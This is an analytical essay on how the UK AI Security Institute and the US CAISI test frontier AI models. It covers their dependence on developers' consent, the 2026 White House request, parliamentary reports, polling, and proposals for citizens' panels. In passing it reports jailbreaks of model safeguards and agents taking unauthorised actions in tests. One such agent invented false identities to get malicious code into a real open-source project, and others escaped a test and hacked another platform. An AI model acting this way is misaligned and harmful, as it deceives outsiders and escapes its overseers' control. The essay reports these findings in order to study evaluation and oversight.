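In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. The published results named the model and its maker, and Anthropic continued to share new models with the institutes.

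In the summer of 2026, AISI published a more embarrassing account of AI agents taking actions it had not authorised during testing. eWeek describes 122 test runs from late July, in which agents with internet access worked on cyber-attack tasks. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent invented false identities and used them to try to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but failed.

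AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks for these runs, so the numbers don't describe what ordinary customers would experience. It probably needed the developers' help to do this, so their consent matters even after a model's release. AISI published the findings even though they also made it look bad, since its own tests had let the agents reach real people and systems. This suggests that keeping everyone comfortable isn't its main concern.

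CAISI has been harsh about a company whose permission it didn't need. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were about 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company could not punish CAISI by withholding them. But CAISI's tone may have had more to do with politics than with access, because the Trump administration wanted to show that American models were better.

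### Findings that stayed private

AISI has sometimes published a critical result without naming the company. In May 2024 it reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to simple tricks for getting past their safeguards, but identified them only by colours. It also publishes trends across many models. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cites AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Results like these are useful to ministers and unlikely to offend any one developer, but they don't help a customer choose between products.

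The most important disputed case involves two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which AISI tested before their launch in June 2026. A peer quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in Parliament's official record, Hansard, said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, some of which could reportedly have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model "regardless".

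The minister told the Lords that AISI publishes its findings and confirmed that it had tested the models, but did not say what it found. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before release, or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. If the peer was right, the testers did their job and the company still had the final say on the release.

By the debate on 16 June, the US government's intervention had made the models unavailable worldwide. One peer said Washington had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who wasn't a US citizen, and another understood that the US had acted because of security flaws. CAISI also tests by agreement, but it belongs to a government that can use export controls against American developers, while AISI has no comparable power behind it.

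Outside evaluators that rely on a company's cooperation can face the same difficulty. In October 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic blacked out parts of the report before METR published it, and refused to give the full text to Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) is his reply to that refusal. Anthropic had argued that publishing the missing parts could help other developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, though someone worried about the speed of AI development might also accept it. It is a weaker reason for keeping the text from MPs who would read it in confidence, and on 4 December Byrne gave the company a week to provide it on those terms.

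The White House may have been behind CAISI's decision to stop publishing its safety reports, so a missing report does not by itself mean that a developer blocked it.

### The White House request of September 2026

AISI's access to new models was already in doubt when the White House's request became public. Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. This led to fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

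On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

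On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. American developers could now share models with AISI early without getting into trouble in the US, but they were still not required to.

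Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption may have been longer. The official's claim about a standing policy suggests that the interruption began before 24 September, although AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied, or it let AISI test a model once the Americans had finished. Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were on sale before the request became public, so if AISI hadn't already tested them before release, the reversal came too late for it to do so.

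A simple account of industry capture, such as Stigler's, in which companies use their money and votes to steer a government, would not predict any of this. Here a government steered the companies, and another country's institute lost out. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have minded one fewer outside test before a launch, but there is no public sign that they asked for the restriction. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers.

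The request still confirms that depending on consent is risky. Anyone who can influence a developer can cut off AISI, and in September that influence came from an administration accountable to American voters. The British public had no say in the decision, and the minister responsible for AISI could not overrule it.

Anthropic's refusal earlier in the month is harder to interpret. It came about five weeks after reports of AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 agents were responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI, whose model was responsible for the other two, let AISI test Astra. This is the pattern we would expect if Anthropic were punishing AISI for critical findings, but nothing public connects the refusal to the reports, and the American policy explains it at least as well. In December, a Foreign Office answer again named Anthropic among the developers with which AISI had strong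 relationships (Reed and Elmore, 2026, in *USA*).

### The October hearing and the committee's report

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already arranged a hearing on AI security for 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's story. One of the suggested questions in the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

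MPs first heard from four AI researchers and safety specialists, then from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally from AISI's director and two senior civil servants. According to the committee's own account, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put that evidence to the companies and asked how they worked with AISI. None of the 11 witnesses came from a trade union or a consumer group, so the public was represented mainly by its elected MPs.

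The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including the chair, belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Voluntary cooperation failed to secure pre-release access in September and may have failed to secure action on a safety disagreement over Fable 5.

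The report identifies ten gaps in British arrangements. Four directly concern AISI's work:

- no legal power to obtain models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no duty to report serious incidents;
- no power to restrict or stop a release.

The other gaps concern definitions of acceptable harm, controls on how developers train models and use them internally, evidence of safety before release, releases that nobody can undo, compensation for victims, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee made recommendations on each gap. It suggested that Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together.

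The committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This closely follows Pitkin's ideas of authorisation and accountability, since voters can remove a government but not the board of Anthropic. It added that research, innovation and academic institutions should inform the decisions. That sentence doesn't mention asking the public, so under this plan most people would influence the level of risk only through elections, in which AI competes with every other issue.

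### The case for staying voluntary

The strongest practical argument against compulsory testing is that, as the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Britain could ban a company from selling an untested model to British customers, but the company might launch later in Britain, or not at all. A British law also would not have removed the White House's request. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between disobeying Britain and annoying their own government, and they would probably have disobeyed Britain.

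A willing company may also give more than a law could require. AISI benefits from conversations with a developer's engineers and from access to versions of models without the usual safeguards. A company under a legal duty might provide only what the law demanded. eWeek points out that legislators would also have to decide whether the duty covered only the underlying model or also an agent with passwords and internet access, which can be much more dangerous.

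AISI isn't asking for the power to set rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would help industry develop standards. AISI has said since 2023 that it is not a regulator, so this position predates the return of its access on 11 October. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

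These arguments are stronger evidence that a law would be difficult than that goodwill is enough. A legal right of access would at least stop a company from refusing just because it disliked the last report. Parliament could also give AISI the power to obtain models but leave enforcement to another body, so that AISI's testers could keep working closely with engineers. Parliament's human rights committee has proposed a new oversight body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), though it would regulate the whole AI supply chain and not only the largest developers.

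Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms meet high standards, and to do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. AISI could do much of this without any developer's permission. But unless another tester took over the early testing, nobody outside the company would then find a new model's flaws before its customers did.

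### The government's position

The UK's Labour government once planned to go further than it has. After the 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, it promised "binding requirements" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI, and a stronger role for the institute. By the spring of 2026, ministers were emphasising that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan defended voluntary testing in July but did not rule out a law.

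In early September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked another company's platform. On 23 September, the day after the new Anthropic and OpenAI models came out, Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

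Andy Burnham went a little further on 30 November. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows the Prime Minister proposing four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. He presented them as the start of an international conversation, not as a bill. He said they came partly from talks with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

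Companies that ask for rules may be sincerely worried or may hope to influence the rules, and a private conversation with the Prime Minister would be useful either way. For AISI, the most important detail is Burnham's suggestion that independent experts could work inside the companies' laboratories. They would probably see far more than AISI's testers see now. But unless a law gave them the right to stay, a company that disliked their findings could ask them to leave.

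## What the public wants and how it could be given a seat

Voters would probably have picked at least two of Burnham's four principles, human control and independent verification, because surveys in Britain and the United States find strong support for both. Surveys can show what the public wants from an institute, but not whether the institute takes it into account.

### What people told the pollsters

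In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly.

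That result doesn't seem to depend much on which answers people are offered. In February, Pew asked a similar question with an added option for people who weren't sure, which 16% chose, and 63% still said "too quickly" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Only 19% were content with the pace, so most of those who were unsure might otherwise have called it about right.

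Quinnipiac University pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes the total of 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree.

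A question about likelihood produced a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In Britain, the most common concerns since 2022 have been the cost of living, the health service and the economy, according to the official statistics agency (ONS, 2026). A government that worked only on voters' top concerns might not have an AI institute.

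The most detailed British evidence is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the second wave of a survey the institute runs with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents answered questions about eight uses of AI. They belonged to a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruited by inviting people at random. Surveys often miss people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, so the researchers made sure to reach enough of them.

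When the researchers asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. Respondents could choose several options, so this isn't quite a demand for a new law. But 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just companies, have the power to stop the use of a product that risks serious harm. According to NatCen, which ran the fieldwork, support for regulation was common across the political spectrum.

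Half of the survey's respondents also felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did. The question covered all decisions about AI, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of AISI, which many of them had probably never heard of.

Britons have become less enthusiastic about AI since then. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 29% of Britons are excited about AI products, down eight percentage points from 2025, and 62% are nervous about them.

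All of these figures need some care, and polls that anyone can join need the most. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison and gives an example of how wrong they can be. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

### Agreement on severe risks and testing

The institutes' most prominent work has public support. AISI's May 2025 research agenda covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse, autonomous AI systems, and AI's effects on people and society. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so, and AISI studies both risks. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for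 government.

The public wants more from testing than the institutes can deliver. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% chose the reverse. Voters in contested American districts and states also favour a new AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

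British opinion is similar. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of people in a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. AISI is not independent of ministers and has no enforcement powers. Hersey (2025) points out in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the poll came out in December 2025, a day after the technology minister had in effect ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future.

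On whether someone independent should test the most powerful models, the public is closer to the AI safety researchers than to the companies that prefer voluntary arrangements. So the researchers' influence on AISI, whatever its faults, doesn't pull the institute away from public opinion on this question.

### Jobs, discrimination and everyday harms

The match is worse on the harms that people expect to meet at work or have already met online.

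| Subject | AISI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Main subject of testing | Main subject of testing |
| Loss of human control | Tests for it and funds research | Partly covered by work on the security of agents |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Within the remit | No visible programme |
| Manipulation and emotional reliance | Has a team on it | No visible programme |
| Jobs | Some research on effects on society | Encourages the use of AI across the economy |
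| Discrimination | Outside the remit since February 2025 | Fairness dropped from NIST's consortium agreement in March 2025 |

Americans were about as likely to tell AP-NORC that the government should prioritize protecting workers as to say it should prioritize human control. In March, 70% had expected AI to reduce job opportunities, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing AI models for nerve-agent risks doesn't help Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

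Governments have mostly assigned the subject of AI and jobs to bodies other than the safety institutes. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave research on AI and employment to the Labor Department, and the British government announced a unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026. This division seems sensible, since people who are good at breaking a chatbot's safeguards have no special knowledge of labour markets. But the institutes often see new models early, so they could measure how well each one does the work of a call-centre employee or a junior accountant and give the results to the economists.

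AISI does better on everyday crime than its critics sometimes suggest, since its remit includes fraud. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 67% of people said they had come across possible AI-generated harms at least a few times, most often false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). The true figures are uncertain because, for each kind of harm, at least a fifth of respondents weren't sure whether AI had produced what they saw.

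Discrimination is the clearest gap. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the general population, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. In the later poll, 91% said AI systems must treat people fairly, according to TechRound, and people put fairness and safety ahead of economic gains. The national average would hide much of this concern because the groups most at risk of discrimination are minorities, and an institute that followed majority opinion alone could easily neglect them.

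Pew compared about 1,000 American AI experts with the general public in a report published in April 2025, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. The groups disagreed about jobs, with 64% of the public but only 39% of the experts expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Dropping bias was therefore not a case of experts overruling the public, and an institute staffed by a cross-section of AI experts might have kept it on its list.

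### How bias left AISI's remit

When the government announced the institute's new name, it said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that AISI could concentrate on the most serious risks. Peter Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change and presented the new emphasis as a way to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said security had been the focus from the start.

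Hogarth's account of where the institute put its effort is mostly right, but the institute had done some work on bias. An early AISI paper on its approach to testing included a case study of whether a model's career advice to teenagers varied with their social background.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope, along with a range of other harms it had earlier promised to tackle. He thought it unclear who would deal with them instead. The AI Now Institute was more worried about AISI's move towards closer work with the military. An institute that tested for bias in systems that choose military targets, for instance, could satisfy Birtwistle but not AI Now.

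A decent argument supports the narrower remit. Any university can measure bias in a model once it is on sale, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons needs people with security clearance and, ideally, access before release. Britain also has an equality regulator and a data protection regulator with legal powers that AISI lacks.

However, those regulators don't normally examine frontier models before launch, when a fault is easiest to fix. A general-purpose model can also be built into thousands of recruitment, lending and benefits systems, and each may inherit its bias. By Pitkin's standard, the government owed the public an explanation for leaving bias out. Kyle explained why security mattered but didn't say who would test the models for discrimination.

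Octavia Field Reid warned in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) that the gap between policy and public expectations could cause a backlash, particularly among minority ethnic groups. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) argues for making AI "safe before sale". Both work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation and commissions surveys about it. The institute used a random sample for its large survey and published the questions, so readers can check the numbers without accepting the conclusions.

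### What a survey cannot settle

Polls can measure how many people are concerned that AI could end humanity, but not how likely AI is to do so. If a poll found that 73% of people were concerned, asking more people wouldn't reveal the probability, and a dangerous model would still be dangerous even if nobody were worried about it.

People also can't worry about uses of AI they have never heard of. Only 18% of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey knew that AI could help assess who is eligible for welfare benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars. An institute that ranked its subjects by public awareness would put driverless cars well ahead of welfare assessments.

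Surveys are more useful for learning how much risk people will accept, and for whose benefit, but the usual questions leave out the tradeoffs. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Respondents couldn't ask how long a pause would last or whether it might delay a useful medicine. Some would have changed their answers if they had known, though nobody can say in which direction.

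The surveys still support giving people a say. Someone who dislikes a brand of car can buy another, but in a June 2026 survey by King's College London (2026), 70% of UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. When people can't avoid a risk by choosing what to buy, they have a stronger claim to influence how the government handles it.

### Citizens' panels on AI

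A citizens' panel is meant to show what people think after they have had time to learn about an issue. Organisers usually draw members by lottery and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Members hear from specialists, question them, discuss the issue and write recommendations.

The best-known British example on AI took place during the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, brought together 11 people from across England as the People's Panel on AI. They spent several days in London, mostly at the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit, and presented seven recommendations at the end of the week.

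The panel asked for a global body to govern AI and a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions. It also wanted training for workers whose jobs would change, better public understanding of AI, more openness, and a continuing national conversation. Its members were more concerned with who would decide and what would happen to people's jobs than with how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, on which they made no recommendation.

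Eleven people are too few to represent a country statistically. The greater weakness was that the government had not commissioned the panel and so had no obligation to respond to it. There is no public sign that the panel led to any of its seven recommendations becoming policy. AISI did not get a citizens' panel of its own.

Belgium's government itself commissioned a panel when it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in 2024. Sixty people, chosen by lottery, met over three weekends and wrote messages on how Europe should use and control AI. They had an official audience and far more time than the British panel. But EU negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so its members could influence only what came afterwards.

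AI companies have also sponsored public deliberation. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. About 500 people in the United States and India discussed the subject in small online groups. This format typically takes hours, while the Belgian panel took days. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

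That answer is useful to a designer and more specific than anything in the polls. CAISI could have used it too, since a few months later it asked for views on the security of agents and heard mostly from companies. But the forum's sponsors are free to ignore the results, and they had an interest in which questions it discussed, because a forum on how agents should behave is less awkward for a company than one on whether to release them.

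Ireland offers the best evidence that a panel can affect policy. Its 2016 Citizens' Assembly recommended liberalising the law on abortion. The Irish parliament had agreed in advance that a committee would consider the recommendations, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum in 2018. Public opinion was already moving, so the change can't be credited to the assembly alone. But unlike the People's Panel, the assembly had a promise that politicians would respond.

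In 2024 AISI surveyed members of the public about how human-like AI systems should be and found that most wanted a system to make clear that it isn't human. It has also surveyed people about using AI for emotional support. These surveys studied behaviour and preferences, but there seems to be no comparable study of which dangers people want AISI to test for.

### Two bodies with places for non-specialists

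A lay member of a board stays for years and, unlike a panel that meets and then disperses, can see what happened to earlier advice. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, has had lay members since it began work in 1991. It licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Experts know far more about these subjects than everyone else, but many other people have strong moral views about them.

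Parliament wrote the balance into Schedule 1 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with human embryos or sperm and eggs outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research of this kind. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups, so specialists always have a substantial voice but can't outvote everyone else.

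The same rule would have changed AISI's leadership a good deal. Ian Hogarth could not have been chair, even after selling his shares, because he had invested in Anthropic. Jade Leung could not have been vice-chair because she had worked at OpenAI. Both have been useful to AISI, so such a rule has a drawback. But neither would have had to leave AISI, because the Act's limits still let specialists fill many of the other seats.

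A lay member need not be typical of the public. The Authority's chairs have included several lawyers and a historian, and ministers appoint the members. The rule keeps the profession from controlling its own regulator, but it doesn't make the board resemble the public.

The Authority has been good at separating scientific questions from moral ones. In 2012 ministers asked it for the public's views on mitochondrial donation, a technique that uses a small amount of a third person's DNA to prevent inherited disease. A panel of scientists reviewed whether the technique was safe enough and likely to work. Separately, the Authority held workshops, ran a survey and invited comments from anyone. People who sent comments were more hostile to the technique than those in the workshops and survey, much as campaigners tend to dominate American dockets. The Authority told ministers there was broad support,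 and Parliament legalised the technique in 2015.

In 2002 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on which treatments are worth their cost, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people who broadly reflected the adult population. Health service employees and people who worked for drug companies or patient groups could not join. Members served for up to three years. They met for a few days at a time to consider moral questions, such as whether a patient's age should affect access to treatment, but did not decide on individual drugs.

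NICE took the council's advice on some questions and rejected it on others. The council said the health service should not value people differently because of their age, although age could matter when it affected how well a treatment worked. NICE put this into its guidance on social values. In 2006 a majority of the council also supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes pay more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt the rule, saying the money would come from other patients who had nobody to plead for them.

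That refusal is close to what Pitkin asked of a representative, because NICE justified it by referring to other members of the public. The council stopped meeting in the 2010s. NICE now convenes separate groups of citizens when it has a question for them, which is more flexible but also lets NICE choose when to ask.

### Whether lay members change decisions

Good evidence on the effect of lay members is scarce because boards seldom make the same decision both with and without them. Antoine Boivin and colleagues came close to this comparison in a randomised trial published in 2014, which involved six communities in Quebec setting priorities for improving the care of people with chronic diseases. Patients took part in the decisions in some communities, while health professionals decided alone in the others.

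The professionals working alone put more emphasis on the technical quality of treatment for particular diseases, while groups that included patients gave more weight to getting an appointment, support for self-care, and links with community organisations. Patients and professionals also influenced each other, and their agreement on priorities rose by 41%. Involving patients made the process 17% more expensive. The trial didn't show that patients' health improved, and professionals in both kinds of community were about equally willing to use the chosen measures.

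Lay people seem to matter much less when the question is narrower and professionals lead the discussion. In a 1972 study of German criminal courts, where lay judges sit alongside professionals with an equal vote, Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel estimated that the lay judges changed the verdict in only 1.4% of cases and the sentence in about 6%. The two kinds of judge usually agreed anyway, so these low figures don't prove that the lay judges were timid. But when they disagreed at first, the professionals generally prevailed.

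Researchers led by Celia Davies observed the early meetings of NICE's Citizens Council and found less deliberation than its designers had hoped. Members often listened to presentations and asked questions without debating much among themselves, though they debated more when the organisers changed the format.

These studies come from health and criminal justice, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an AI institute would gain more from involving lay people in choosing what to test than in interpreting results. The Quebec priorities shifted from technical performance towards the problems people meet in daily life, and one might expect a similar shift for AI.

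### Secrecy, clearance and tokenism

Thirty people chosen by lottery could advise an institute on its priorities without seeing sensitive test results. They could advise, for example, on whether fraud against pensioners deserves more testing than it gets. An institute that tests whether models can help with weapons has good reasons to withhold some results from lay members. Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals, and a developer might refuse to hand over a new model if strangers could discuss it.

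British institutions already trust unvetted people with secrets when there is good reason. Jurors in the trial of Erol Incedal, whom prosecutors accused of planning a terrorist attack, heard some of the evidence in private in 2014 and had to keep it secret. MPs on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee see secret material without the vetting that officials undergo, although the Official Secrets Act binds them. AISI could also ask a few lay members to undergo a lower level of vetting than its testers do. That would still exclude many recent immigrants, who may have particular reasons to worry about AI errors.

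Timing is also a difficulty, because a developer may give AISI a model a week or two before release, which is too little time to convene a citizens' panel. The panel would instead have to set general priorities once or twice a year and later check whether AISI had followed them. Cost is less of an obstacle. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people for six weekends in 2020, cost a little over £500,000, or less than 1% of AISI's annual budget.

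The charge of tokenism is harder to answer. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. She classed most consultation as tokenism, because people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. One lay member among a dozen engineers would be in that position. After a few years on the board, that person might also come to share the engineers' views, as Kwak would predict. Short terms and several lay seats would reduce both problems.

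A citizens' panel can be tokenistic even if it is large and its members are independent. Whoever chooses the speakers can influence its conclusions, and a panel on AI would hear very different things from an Anthropic engineer, a researcher who studies extinction risk and a union official. Yew and Judge's worry about testing also applies to panels, since ministers could cite a well-run one as a reason not to pass a law. A panel might still be more persuasive than the politicians who convened it, since 39% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

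Giving a panel the final say would go too far, because its members answer to nobody, including voters. A duty to reply seems a better compromise. AISI's directors could publish the panel's priorities, say within three months which ones they would act on, and give reasons for refusing the rest, as NICE did with the rule of rescue. A minister could then overrule the panel on bias, but would have to say who else would test for it.
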